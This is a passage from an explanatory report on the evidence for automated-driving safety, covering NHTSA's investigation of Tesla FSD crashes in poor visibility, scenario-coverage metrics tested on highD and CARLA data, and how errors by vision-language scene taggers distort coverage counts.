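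Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes with FSD engaged. The agency believes this could have led to under-reporting in parts of the period. Tesla also keeps some of what it does report confidential. After a fatal crash in New Jersey in August 2026, which is not among the nine, it withheld the crash description and the software version, according to UA.News' *Tesla confirms assistance system before fatal New Jersey crash*. Without the description, outside researchers cannot tell whether glare or fog was present.

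Tesla did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's request for comment on the upgrade, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'* (2026). On an earnings call in April 2025, the company had said that a new technique, "direct photon counting", eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. In its letter, NHTSA requests the tests behind this claim and everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. The letter does not describe the document's contents, and the title alone does not show that radar would have prevented any of the crashes. Tesla's answers were due on August 12, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of the 24 questions, including those on photon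 counting, the radar document and the individual crashes.

### Nine crashes without a denominator

The crash rate for FSD in poor visibility is the number of crashes in those conditions divided by the miles driven in them with FSD engaged. NHTSA's documents include the number of crashes but not the miles.

If Teslas drove 5 billion miles with FSD over the period of the nine crashes, and 0.1% of those miles were in glare, fog or dust, there was one known crash for every 560,000 miles in such conditions. If the share was 2%, there was one for every 11 million. These inputs are invented, but they show how much the crash rate depends on the share of miles driven in poor visibility, which nobody has published in the investigation. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, which will give the total, but not for a breakdown by visibility.

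The crash count is also uncertain. Tesla's labelling problems may have hidden some crashes, and six more are under review. Even if nine were the complete count, chance variation alone would give a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 17 for the expected number of crashes from the same driving. A crash rate also wouldn't give the degradation detector's miss rate, because the software can fail to detect fog on an empty road without causing a crash.

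Estimating the missing miles directly looks more promising than replacing them with Cicchino's measure, which is how often other vehicles hit the same cars from behind. A car's position, heading and the time of day determine where the sun is relative to the car, and weather records show where there was fog. The estimates would be rough, particularly for local dust, but they would still rule out much of the range in the example. Cicchino's measure transfers poorly to FSD in fog. If FSD brakes for things that are not there when its view is poor, it may cause some of the rear impacts that are supposed to measure exposure.

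Tesla already divides some of its mileage by condition. For its driverless taxi service, a separate and much smaller operation, it reported about 3.1 million miles between January 22 and October 18, 2026, including 862,000 at night and 113,000 in rain. TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026) reports that no airbag deployed in any of those miles. The mileage for each condition lets a reader judge how strong this evidence is. With no deployments in 113,000 rain miles, the 95% upper bound on the deployment rate is about one per 38,000 miles. Tesla's own estimate for human drivers over the whole distance is equivalent to one per 760,000 miles, so most human drivers covering the same rain miles would also have had no deployments.

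### What a fleet-wide rate can establish

Tesla publishes both the crash counts and the miles driven for FSD. In the October 2026 figures, reported in Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km*, cars with FSD engaged drove 9.48 billion miles in North America over twelve months and had 1,579 major collisions, or one per 6.0 million miles. A major collision is one in which an airbag or another restraint deployed. Teslas driven manually with active safety features on had one per 2.0 million miles, and Tesla estimates the US average at one per 660,000.

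This mileage cannot be used to calculate a meaningful crash rate from the nine crashes, which would come to about one per billion miles. The mileage covers all conditions, and the twelve months do not include November 2023, when the fatal crash happened.

Like an aggregate miss rate, the fleet-wide rate can hide a weak condition. Suppose that 1% of FSD miles are in degraded visibility and that major collisions are ten times as frequent there as elsewhere. The overall rate is then only 9% higher than the rate in clear conditions. With an overall figure of one per 6.0 million miles, cars would have one major collision per 6.5 million miles in clear conditions and one per 655,000 in glare, fog or dust. The second figure is about the same as Tesla's estimate for the average American car in all conditions. (Human drivers may also crash more often in fog, so a fair comparison would need their rate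 in fog.)

The fleet figures would set an upper limit on the rate of major collisions in poor visibility only if the share of miles driven in those conditions were known. If that share were 1%, the rate could not have exceeded one per 60,000 miles, even if all 1,579 major collisions had happened in poor visibility. That limit is too high to be reassuring.

Fleet-wide rates still have advantages that slices lack. They count actual collisions rather than missed detections. They weight each condition by how much the fleet drives in it, so nobody has to estimate exposure. They also include conditions that nobody thought to list. If reflective strips like those in Kidd and Spivey's experiment caused FSD to hit pedestrians, the fleet's total would include those collisions even if nobody had identified the cause. Someone deciding whether FSD reduces deaths and injuries overall needs such a total,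 because a system that does badly in fog could still prevent more harm on clear roads than it causes.

Tesla's comparison of FSD with manual driving may be biased because drivers choose when to engage FSD, and they may switch it off in the conditions where it would do worst. Comparing cars from one fleet with the same sensors, which Tesla Mag counts as a strength, doesn't remove this bias. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard supporting its requests for regulatory exemptions, makes some allowance for differences between roads. It reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions with FSD than with manual driving across all classes of road. This removes one source of bias but doesn't account for weather, since a motorway in fog belongs to the same class as a motorway in sunshine.

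The comparison with the US average is weaker. Tesla acknowledges that it had to make assumptions about unreported crashes and about differences between its data and the government's. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, a critique of the November 2025 edition, the safety researcher Phil Koopman calls the company's headline claims "marketing puffery" and points out that the average American car in the comparison is more than 12 years old. His objection applies less to the comparison with other Teslas, which are newer and have automatic braking.

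Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the system was active at any time in the five seconds before impact, while NHTSA's letter uses a 15-second window. If FSD hands control back in dense fog and the car crashes eight seconds later, the crash is relevant to NHTSA's investigation, but Tesla does not attribute it to FSD. All these rates also describe FSD with a supervising driver, who may have compensated for many of its failures.

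### A coverage qualification for the public evidence

A coverage qualification could set out which claims the fleet figures and NHTSA's documents support:

| Claim about FSD | Evidence | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Major collisions per mile, all conditions, with a supervising driver | 1,579 collisions in 9.48 billion miles | Sufficient |
| Crash rate in glare, fog or dust | Nine crashes, six more under review, no mileage | Insufficient |
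| Share of impaired views that the software recognises | Crashes in which it failed or warned late, no count of successes | Insufficient |
| Benefit of the updated degradation detection | Tesla's analysis that it may have affected three of nine crashes | Insufficient |

The evidence in the second row is compatible with both a high and a low crash rate, which makes glare, fog and dust an undercovered slice. NHTSA's letter quotes a post by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, saying that FSD "can operate in all conditions". If the agency's account of the crashes is right, a handful of them is enough to contradict that claim, but establishing how often FSD fails would take far more data.

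The letter also quotes a post in which Tesla argues that FSD can react safely to any scenario, however rare, because its fleet has driven so many miles. That mileage makes it likely that some car has met a rare condition, but it doesn't show that anyone later identified the encounter or checked how the system responded. Tesla's admission about its labelling suggests that this can be difficult even for crashes.

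NHTSA has asked Tesla for data that could improve the third row. For two versions of the software that recognises impaired vision, it requested the size of the test set, the number of examples with fog, glare or dust, and the counts of correct detections, misses and false alarms. If Tesla can separate those counts by condition, the agency could calculate a miss rate for fog with an interval around it. NHTSA also asked how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. Neither answer would supply the missing mileage, but both would describe perception more directly than crash reports can.

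Each row would also need a software version. Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD in November 2026, after all nine crashes. The company claims that a new component for processing camera images has brought a 25-fold improvement in how often drivers must intervene in safety-critical situations. Sözcü's *Tesla yeni yazılımını tanıttı* notes that Tesla has not explained how it calculated the figure. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the comparison included any driving in glare or fog.

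## Scenario categories and coverage measured on German motorway recordings

Engineers who test automated driving divide recordings into scenarios and sort the scenarios into categories so that they can name and find conditions such as fog, then count how often each occurs. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, used ten such categories to calculate coverage for more than 200,000 scenarios from German motorways. Some of their coverage scores reached 100%, but they did not check any weather or light conditions.

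### From a scenario category to a test case

A scenario is a stretch of driving seen from one vehicle, called the ego vehicle, including what the vehicles around it do. A scenario category describes a type of scenario in words, without numbers. The category "cut-in", for example, covers every situation in which another vehicle changes lanes and becomes the one directly ahead. In a concrete scenario from this category, the ego vehicle might be travelling at 110 km/h when a van doing 95 km/h moves into its lane 20 metres ahead. As an intermediate step, engineers often define a logical scenario, which gives a range for each quantity, such as a gap of 10 to 60 metres. They can then draw values from these ranges to produce as many concrete scenarios as they need.

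Tags add details that the category leaves open, such as the type of road, the weather, the light, the kinds of vehicles nearby and their manoeuvres. The van's cut-in could have the tags "motorway", "rain" and "vehicle alongside on the left". The last tag matters because the ego vehicle can't swerve left to avoid the van if another vehicle is there.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has published three standards for this work, including ISO 34503 (2023), a taxonomy for describing an ODD, and ISO 34504 (*Road vehicles*, 2024), which provides tags for categorising scenarios. A developer whose ODD description includes rain can look up the corresponding tag and count the recorded scenarios that have it. ISO 34504 applies to systems at automation level 3 and above, which excludes driver assistance such as AEB and FSD.

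ISO's *Road vehicles* (ISO 34505, 2025) covers how to turn scenarios into test cases. A test case has an identifier, an objective, inputs, steps, a test platform and an expected result. For the van's cut-in, an engineer might choose a simulator as the platform and "no collision" as the expected result. The standard also contains methods for evaluating coverage and for evaluating test cases by how frequent, critical or complex their scenarios are. Most clauses contain requirements, but the clause on coverage after testing has only recommendations, so a developer can probably comply without reaching any particular level of coverage.

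A scenario category with many recordings can still leave a perception slice empty. A developer with 3,000 recorded cut-ins may have none in low sun, and would not know this unless someone had tagged glare. With the tag, the developer can count the cut-ins in glare and calculate how often the detector missed the vehicle cutting in. The combination matters more for safety than glare or a cut-in alone. If glare hides a car 100 metres ahead in another lane for a second, the ego vehicle usually has time to recover, but it may not if the car has just moved in 15 metres ahead.

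### Four coverage metrics

De Gelder and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO wanted to know whether a collection of scenarios covers the ODD and whether it accounts for everything relevant in the recordings the scenarios came from. Their tag metric addresses the first question, and their other three metrics address the second.

**Tags.** The user chooses a number n of scenarios that each pair of tag and category should have. The score is

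tag coverage = Σ min(n, N) / (n × number of tags × number of categories),

where N is the number of scenarios with a given tag in a given category, and the sum runs over all pairs. Suppose there are two tags, "car nearby" and "truck nearby", and two categories, cut-in and cut-out, in which the vehicle ahead leaves the lane. The recordings contain 40 cut-ins with a car nearby, 10 cut-ins with a truck, 25 cut-outs with a car and 4 cut-outs with a truck. For n = 10, coverage is (10 + 10 + 10 + 4) / 40, or 85%. Because each count stops at n, the 30 surplus cut-ins with a car do not make up for the 6 missing cut-outs with a truck. For n = 1, coverage is 100%.

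**Time.** Several scenarios can happen at once, for example when the car ahead brakes while another overtakes. If M is the number of scenarios under way at a given moment, then

time coverage = Σ min(n, M) / (n × number of moments).

Suppose a recording has ten moments, of which three have two scenarios each, five have one and two have none. Time coverage is 8/10, or 80%, for n = 1, and (3 × 2 + 5 × 1) / 20, or 55%, for n = 2.

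**Actors.** The user first decides which road users are relevant. They could be all vehicles that come within 50 metres of the ego vehicle, or all emergency vehicles. Then

actor coverage = relevant actors that take part in at least one scenario / all relevant actors.

If five vehicles come within 50 metres and four of them take part in a scenario at some point, actor coverage is 80%.

**Actors over time.** A vehicle can pass close to the ego vehicle without being part of any scenario, then join one when it is farther away. Actor coverage counts it as covered, even though no scenario includes the close encounter. The fourth metric therefore calculates the share of each relevant actor's relevant time in which at least one scenario includes it, and averages these shares across actors. Suppose that scenarios include two of five vehicles for all of their time within 50 metres, one for half of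 it, and two for none of it. The score is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) / 5, or 50%. Actor coverage would still be 80% if one of the last two vehicles joined a scenario when it was farther away.

### What the motorway recordings covered

De Gelder and colleagues tried the metrics on highD, a public dataset of traffic at six places on German motorways. Its makers filmed the traffic from drones and extracted the paths of the cars and trucks, which total more than 40,000 km of driving. The TNO team treated each vehicle in turn as the ego vehicle and assumed that it could see every other vehicle within 100 metres. They excluded vehicles with very short paths, which left 109,986 ego vehicles. Software then searched for ten scenario categories by checking what each ego vehicle and its neighbours did.

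The team used 18 tags to describe a nearby vehicle's type, starting position, manoeuvres and speed relative to the ego vehicle. A tag counts only once per scenario, however many vehicles it applies to. The table lists the number of scenarios in each category and the tag with the fewest examples.

| Scenario category | Scenarios | Rarest tag | Scenarios with that tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead cruising | 102,308 | Another vehicle changing lane to the right | 4,154 |
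| Vehicle ahead accelerating | 22,296 | Another vehicle changing lane to the right | 1,127 |
| Vehicle ahead decelerating | 20,351 | Another vehicle changing lane to the right | 982 |
| Approaching a slower vehicle | 5,052 | Vehicle alongside on the right | 201 |
| Cut-in ahead | 2,992 | Vehicle alongside on the left | 161 |
| Cut-out ahead | 3,069 | Vehicle alongside on the right | 95 |
| Ego changing lane with a vehicle behind | 2,156 | Another vehicle changing lane to the right | 12 |
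| Ego merging into an occupied lane | 819 | Another vehicle changing lane to the left | 13 |
| Ego overtaking | 38,147 | Vehicle alongside on the left | 870 |
| Another vehicle overtaking ego | 40,307 | Vehicle alongside on the left | 1,151 |

The 18 tags and 10 categories form 180 pairs. Every pair has at least 10 scenarios, so tag coverage is 100% for n = 10. For n = 100, nine pairs have fewer than 100 scenarios, and the published counts give a score of 96.6%. For n = 1,000, the score is 88.2%. Most of the shortfall comes from the two categories in which the ego vehicle changes lanes.

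A score of 100% for n = 10 is weak evidence for a safety claim. If a system handles ten independent examples of a pair without failing, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate for that pair is still 26%. With a Bonferroni correction for 180 pairs, a tester would need 815 examples of each pair to lower the bound to 1%. The highD scenarios are also not independent, because neighbouring vehicles each served as the ego vehicle, so one truck's lane change can appear in several scenarios. De Gelder and colleagues leave the choice of n to the user and suggest other statistical methods for setting it.

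Time coverage was about 75% for n = 1. In the remaining quarter of the time, either no other vehicle was in view or none was doing anything that fitted the ten categories. The team found that an eleventh category describing this time, "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle", would bring coverage to 100%. But vaguer categories would raise the score just as well, and the team notes that "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road" are enough for full time coverage of any recording.

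An eleventh category would also make full tag coverage impossible. One of the 18 tags is for a vehicle that starts in the same lane ahead of the ego vehicle, and no scenario without a leading vehicle can have it. At least one of the 198 category-tag pairs would therefore always be empty. As de Gelder and colleagues note more generally, accounting for everything in the recordings takes many categories, including rare ones, but each rare category makes full tag coverage harder to reach.

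For the two actor metrics, the team counted a vehicle as covered only if it defined a scenario, such as the one cutting in. Actor coverage was 100% only for vehicles in the ego vehicle's own lane and at most 10 metres ahead. It was lower at 15 metres because the second vehicle ahead, which no category describes, can be that close in a traffic jam. Coverage dropped substantially when the team included neighbouring lanes or vehicles behind. Coverage of actors over time followed the same pattern and was generally a little lower.

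Some of these gaps could matter for safety. A vehicle two lanes away never defines any of the ten categories. On a three-lane motorway, that vehicle and the ego vehicle can both move into the middle lane at the same moment, and no category covers this. The actor metrics direct an engineer to the vehicles that the categories leave out, though they do not identify the danger. False detections in the automatic search also inflate these scores, and missed scenarios lower them.

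HighD contains the paths of vehicles but no recordings from the vehicles' own cameras or radar. The experiment also assumes perfect sight up to 100 metres, so it does not test perception. Its coverage scores describe traffic situations. A perception team could apply the same formulas to its own test data if it tagged the conditions that affect its sensors.

### The SUNRISE review

Two of the three TNO researchers returned to coverage a year later in a review for SUNRISE, an EU-funded project that developed a process for assessing the safety of automated vehicles. *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (De Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025) kept the four formulas unchanged but interpreted them more cautiously.

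According to the review, a low coverage score can have a harmless cause. A test set may have no examples of rain inside a tunnel because it does not rain there. An engineer who treated this pair as a gap would waste time searching for examples, but excluding every empty pair as irrelevant could hide a real gap. Someone has to examine the empty pairs individually, so a published list of them is more useful than the percentage alone.

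The review also concludes that no single metric captures coverage, because a test set can cover the range of speeds well but the weather badly. The 2024 paper left the question of how high a score should be to future work. In the review, de Gelder and colleagues advise against relying on absolute values and recommend interpreting each score in context.

The review describes six properties of scenarios, including coverage, exposure (how often a scenario occurs) and criticality (how dangerous it is). The most dangerous scenarios are often rare, so a developer who fills a test set with near-collisions will cover them better but make the set less like ordinary driving. In the SUNRISE process, engineers assess coverage after running the tests and return to the scenario databases if they need more scenarios. They can then use exposure as a weight in the safety case.

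### Counting every possible combination

The tag metric pairs each tag with each category but does not combine tags with each other, so it would miss a gap like the one in Foretellix's example of overtaking on the right at high speed.

Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023), in *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*, count whole combinations of features. They cut recordings into segments, each a drive through one junction or along one section of road. For each feature, they write a logical formula that software can check against a segment. For example, the ego vehicle counts as driving through a junction if its road is part of a junction in at least 80% of the time steps. A pedestrian counts as crossing if they are ever in the ego vehicle's lane and no more than 10 metres ahead. The set of features present in a segment is its scenario class, and coverage is the number of classes observed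 divided by the number possible.

With n independent yes-or-no features, there are 2ⁿ possible classes. For example, there are eight classes if the ego vehicle either turns left or goes straight, oncoming traffic is either present or absent, and a pedestrian either crosses or does not. A recording that contains only one of these classes has 12.5% coverage.

Real features depend on one another, since a driver can change lanes only on a road with several lanes. Schallau and colleagues therefore arrange the features in a tree, in which a feature can occur only if the one above it does. They calculate the number of possible classes from the bottom of the tree upwards:

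- A feature with nothing below it counts as 1.
- If exactly one of the features below must be present, their counts are added.
- If all of them must be present, their counts are multiplied.
- If each may be present or absent, 1 is added to each count and the results are multiplied.

In a small example tree, every segment has a road type and a type of weather. The road is a junction, a single-lane road or a multi-lane road, and on a multi-lane road the driver may or may not change lanes, which gives 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 options. The weather is clear or rainy, so there are 4 × 2 = 8 possible classes. Treating the same six features as independent would give 2⁶ = 64 classes, most of which make no sense, such as a segment that is both a junction and a single-lane road. Even 8 is an upper limit, because a tree can permit combinations that never occur on a real road.

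The researchers tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator. They ran 100 simulations of five minutes each, with up to 200 vehicles and 30 pedestrians, and chose one of three towns, the weather and the time of day at random for each run. By treating each vehicle in turn as the ego vehicle, they obtained 113,767 segments and 1,104 hours of driving. They then calculated coverage for the full tree and for parts of it:

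| Features included | Share of possible classes observed |
|---|---|
| Roads, lanes and signs | 100% |
| Weather, time of day and traffic density | 97% |
| Pedestrians crossing, in each environment | Over 90% |
| Other road users | 72% |
| Roads, lanes, signs and other road users | 48% |
| Full tree | 26% |

The same recordings therefore have a coverage of 100% or 26%, depending on how many features are combined. The full tree has about 5,000 possible classes, and 3,702 of them never appeared. That is too many to review, so Schallau and colleagues also looked for pairs of features that never occurred together, and found only five. One was a yield sign with heavy traffic. The three towns had a single yield sign between them, at a junction on a small side road, so the gap came from the choice of maps. Driving more in the same towns would have been an inefficient way to fill it.

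The highD and CARLA scores are not comparable because they are measured against different totals. De Gelder and colleagues reached 100% on highD by covering 180 pairs. Counting every combination of their 18 tags would instead give a total of 2¹⁸, or 262,144, for each category. Many of those combinations could not occur, but highD would cover only a small share of the rest. Both ways of counting are valid, but a coverage percentage must be reported with its total.

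The 1,104 hours also contain less variety than 1,104 hours of independent driving would. They come from about eight hours of simulated time, recorded from about 130 vehicles on average. All vehicles in a run shared the same town, weather and time of day, so the experiment had only 100 independent draws of those conditions. Pedestrian data has the same clustering problem, but here each cluster is a whole simulation.

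### Why rare classes take so long to appear

When Schallau and colleagues combined roads, lanes and signs with other road users, they observed 175 classes, 15 of which accounted for 75% of the segments. In data like these, coverage rises quickly at first because nearly every segment belongs to a new class, then slows as most segments repeat a common one.

This is the coupon collector's problem. A collector buys packets that each contain one random coupon and wants a complete set. If there are ten equally common coupons, the collector needs about 29 packets on average, ten of them to find the last coupon. When some coupons are rarer than others, the number of packets needed depends largely on the rarest ones.

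If a scenario class makes up one in 1,000 independent segments, it takes 1,000 segments on average to see it once. A 95% chance of seeing it takes 2,995 segments, by the formula for a clean run, and a 95% chance of seeing all of ten such classes takes about 5,300. For a class that makes up one in 100,000 segments, a 95% chance takes about 300,000.

Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, applied this argument to highD. A neural network sorted three-second pieces of traffic into categories that it formed itself, and the researchers repeated this with different numbers of categories. They then imagined one further category that the data had missed, assigned it a frequency, and simulated random draws until every category had appeared. The table shows how many scenarios they needed for a 95%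 chance of a complete set:

| Frequency of the unseen category | 64 categories | 128 categories | 253 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,853 | 29,986 | 35,773 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,544 | 35,549 | 39,144 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 296,881 | 301,999 | 296,292 |

In the first row, the number rises about ninefold between 64 and 253 categories. A finer division creates known categories that are themselves rarer than one in 1,000, and the simulation must run until those appear too. In the last row, the unseen category is so rare that the others hardly affect the number. Broad categories can reduce the data a developer needs, but they may combine situations that a driving system handles very differently. Roßberg and colleagues had no reliable way to determine the right number of categories.

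The figures are approximate because the team ran 100,000 simulation repetitions, and the intended precision would have needed trillions. The researchers also selected roughly equal numbers of scenarios in which a vehicle kept its lane, moved left or moved right, although drivers keep their lane most of the time. With realistic frequencies, lane-change categories would be rarer, and a complete set would probably take more data.

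### What a full score leaves out

A developer can reach 100% coverage by leaving difficult conditions off the list. Suppose an ODD includes fog and the highD recordings contain none. With the 18 tags that de Gelder and colleagues used, tag coverage for n = 10 is 100%. Adding a fog tag lowers the score to 18/19, or 94.7%. Readers could not tell from the first score that fog was missing, and they might take the second for a minor shortfall. Omitting difficult conditions is more tempting where approval depends on coverage, as it does under UN Regulation No. 185.

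Roßberg and colleagues object that tag-based methods cannot detect unknown scenarios that no tag describes, because the tags depend on expert knowledge. De Gelder and colleagues had already answered part of this objection. They recommend deriving the tags from the ODD description, which gives a developer less freedom to omit fog. They also suggest using the time and actor metrics to justify the list of categories. In their experiment, those metrics exposed omissions, including the time without a leading vehicle and the vehicles two lanes away.

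The metrics can reveal an omission when it leaves some time or some vehicle not covered by any scenario category. They cannot reveal that glare during a cut-in went untagged, because the software already classifies the event as a cut-in and all the scores stay the same with or without the glare tag. They also cannot reveal a condition that never occurred while the drones were filming.

De Gelder and colleagues use a separate term, completeness, for the extent to which data are free from missing values. Coverage cannot show this, they point out, because recordings can have high coverage even if the paths of some vehicles are missing. They left it to future research to measure completeness and to determine how far an ODD matches the conditions that a vehicle actually meets.

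The 2025 review made little progress on measuring completeness. It defines completeness as depth, meaning whether a scenario description contains all the information that an analysis needs. That information depends on the system's sensors. In the review's example, the colour of the vehicle ahead matters only if the system responds to it. By the same reasoning, a description without glare is incomplete for a camera-based system. The review found no numerical measure of completeness for driving scenarios. The closest was an argument by other researchers that a set of categories is complete when it adequately captures all relevant driving situations, but they did not explain what "adequately" means.

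The review cites two widely used criteria for a coverage score, that it should be a percentage and that 100% should be achievable in practice. Both require a finite list with a known total, which makes the problem hard to avoid. An open-ended measure, such as the number of different sequences of manoeuvres in the recordings, can include sequences that nobody had listed, but it cannot be converted to a percentage because nobody knows how many sequences exist.

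Roßberg and colleagues used a network to form the categories instead of listing them by hand. The network received only the positions and speeds of up to nine vehicles, so it might detect an unusual pattern of movement but could not distinguish a cut-in in glare from the same cut-in under cloud. Their calculation with an unseen category has the same limit, since it concerns how often patterns of movement occur.

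The SUNRISE process also includes monitoring after deployment, when engineers can look for scenarios unlike those in the databases and add them. Such monitoring could reveal conditions missing from every list, but only after vehicles have encountered them in traffic, and only if the recordings show what was unusual.

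## SCOUT: letting a model label which scenarios the data contain

De Gelder and colleagues could search highD for cut-ins with simple rules because the dataset already contained every vehicle's path. Most test fleets record camera images and other sensor data, and a coverage score for those recordings depends on labels for what each one contains. If nobody labels fog, for example, the fog count is zero even if the fleet recorded many foggy drives.

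In *SCOUT*, Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) say that a human annotator takes 10 to 15 minutes to label a scene lasting 5 to 15 seconds. At that rate, one person working full-time would need about eight to twelve years to label their 90,000 scenes. *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026) likewise calls manual identification of scenarios prohibitively expensive.

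Many researchers therefore use a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. *DriveWAM* (2026) tagged 306,152 driving clips this way and used the tags to choose a test set. *AXE* (2026) based its tags on ISO 34504 but kept only those that can be judged from a single forward camera's images. Running these models on a whole fleet's data is expensive. Yildiz and colleagues at Stanford University and the autonomous-vehicle company Nuro therefore trained a much smaller model to reproduce the vision-language model's labels.

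### How SCOUT gets its labels

SCOUT's categories come from SHRP2, a US study that put instruments in ordinary drivers' cars and catalogued conflicts, or situations with a raised risk of a crash. SCOUT uses 68 conflict types in four groups: vehicles travelling in the same direction, vehicles travelling in opposite directions, a vehicle turning across or into another's path, and vehicles crossing at an intersection. It marks each type as present or absent in each scene. Its labels could show that a dataset has few head-on conflicts, but not that it has no fog, because no category covers weather or light.

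The team built SCOUT in five steps:

1. Software cut Nuro's recordings into scenes wherever the onboard sensors indicated an interesting event, for example from deceleration or the distance to a collision.
2. An annotation process labelled 10,000 randomly chosen scenes, which served as the reference.
3. The team trained a vision-language model, Gemma-3-12B, on 8,000 of these. The model received five to eight still frames per scene and the definitions of the conflicts.
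4. This "teacher" model labelled the other 80,000 scenes.
5. The team trained SCOUT to reproduce the teacher's labels, a technique called distillation.

SCOUT takes latent features as input rather than processing camera images itself. Latent features are the intermediate numbers that the car's own perception networks compute from sensor data. The car already needs them to drive, so reusing them takes little extra computation.

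On one graphics card, the teacher takes 69.4 seconds per scene and uses 42.7 GB of memory, while SCOUT takes 7.3 seconds and uses 1.6 GB. Generating the teacher's 80,000 training labels would take about 1,540 hours on such a card. SCOUT would have to label roughly 90,000 more scenes to save that much computing time, which is realistic for a company that records new drives every day.

### Whether anyone checked the labels

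Yildiz and colleagues compared both models' labels with the reference labels for the 2,000 held-out scenes. The table gives the precision and recall of each model's "yes" labels.

| Conflict group | Teacher: precision | Teacher: recall | SCOUT: precision | SCOUT: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Opposite directions | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Turning | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
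| Crossing paths | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

SCOUT's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.80, close to the teacher's 0.84 and far above the 0.58 of a simple statistical model with the same inputs as SCOUT.

The paper is inconsistent about where the reference labels came from. It says in one place that domain experts labelled the 2,000 scenes manually, and in another that the labels came from an "expert-designed majorly-automated annotator" and the team treated them as human labels. The scores therefore measure SCOUT's agreement with a reference other than the teacher, but they do not establish how well it agrees with people. If the automated annotator makes systematic mistakes, a model that reproduces them will score higher than one that labels the same scenes correctly.

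The averages are also a poor measure of how well rare conflicts are labeled. They equal the mean of the four group scores, so poor labels for a rare conflict can have little effect on its group's score. The paper's other two figures for the teacher are hard to reconcile. All the teacher's labels matched the reference in 76.2% of scenes, and 84.5% of its individual labels matched overall. If both figures are taken literally, an average of about 44 of the 68 labels were wrong in each remaining scene. That is implausible, so the team probably calculated the second figure differently.

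### What tag errors do to a rare slice

Suppose a test set has 10,000 frames, of which 100 belong to a slice. A tagger correctly tags 90% of these and wrongly tags 5% of the other 9,900. It tags 90 + 495 = 585 frames, and about 15% of them belong to the slice. Anyone who counts tags will think the slice is almost six times its actual size.

The errors also hide poor performance. Suppose the detector fails in 40% of frames inside the slice and 5% of frames outside it. The 585 tagged frames then include 36 failures in frames that belong to the slice and about 25 in frames that don't, a failure rate of 10%. The slice therefore looks well covered and only moderately difficult.

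The same tagger does much less damage to a common slice:

| Frames that belong | Frames tagged | Share of tagged frames that belong | Failure rate in tagged frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0% | 5% |
| 10 | 509 | 2% | 6% |
| 100 | 585 | 15% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1,350 | 67% | 28% |
| 2,000 | 2,200 | 82% | 34% |

In the first row, a missing slice appears to have 500 frames and average performance, so a coverage report based on these tags would hide the gap.

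A better tagger has the same problem on rarer slices. If it wrongly tags 0.5% of frames instead of 5%, but only one frame in 1,000 belongs to the slice instead of one in 100, precision is again 15%. *DriveWAM* draws part of its test set from tags that occur in fewer than 1% of clips, where even a low rate of false tags can matter.

Overall accuracy does not show how much the tagger overcounts. In the example with 100 true frames, the tagger labels 95% of all frames correctly, but a program that never applied the tag would label 99% correctly. The ratio of recall to precision is more informative because it equals the number of tagged frames divided by the number that should be tagged. In the example, it is 0.90/0.154, or 5.85.

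In *AnchorReasoning* (2026), for example, software that recognised the colour of traffic lights agreed with human labels for 98% of 5,300 lights but found only 42% of the yellow ones. A looser threshold raised this to 87%, but precision fell from 0.95 to 0.06 because the software labelled many red lights as yellow. The stricter threshold would make yellow lights look less than half as common as they are, and the looser one more than 14 times as common. The researchers kept the stricter threshold and had people label the yellow lights.

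Tag errors can also concentrate in conditions that are hard to see. Yoo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm*, asked a vision-language model for the weather in 800 frames from northern Europe, 100 for each combination of weather and time of day:

| Weather | Correct by day | Correct at night |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 89% | 90% |
| Dense fog | 96% | 65% |
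| Light fog | 56% | 9% |
| Clear | 75% | 21% |

Two other models found only 4% and 5% of the light fog at night. Some other errors came from definitions. The model answered "snow" for 53 of the 200 clear frames, and in 47 of those it also reported snow on the road. It may have been describing the ground, while the dataset's makers had labelled the weather. A written definition of each tag could prevent such errors, but it won't help a model detect light fog at night.

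### Checking and correcting the counts

The most direct remedy is to have a person check random samples of the tagged and untagged frames. Suppose they check 300 of the 585 tagged frames and find that 46 belong in the slice. The 95% interval for precision is 12% to 20%, so between 68 and 116 of the tagged frames belong. This check doesn't measure how many frames the tagger missed. If the person also checks 700 untagged frames and finds none that belong, the 95% upper bound on missed frames is about 40. The slice therefore has between about 70 and 160 frames, and the count of 585 is clearly too high.

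The second sample has to be large because missed frames are rare among the untagged ones. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) checked 60 examples per attribute, which is workable for common attributes such as dark clothing. In the example here, if a check of 60 untagged frames found no misses, there could still be 458 missed frames. The samples should also come from many different drives, because frames from one drive, like pedestrians in one frame, are weak evidence. People make labeling mistakes too, so *AnchorReasoning* calls its results agreement rather than accuracy, and SliceNav, a method for choosing what to test next, also considers how much annotators agree.

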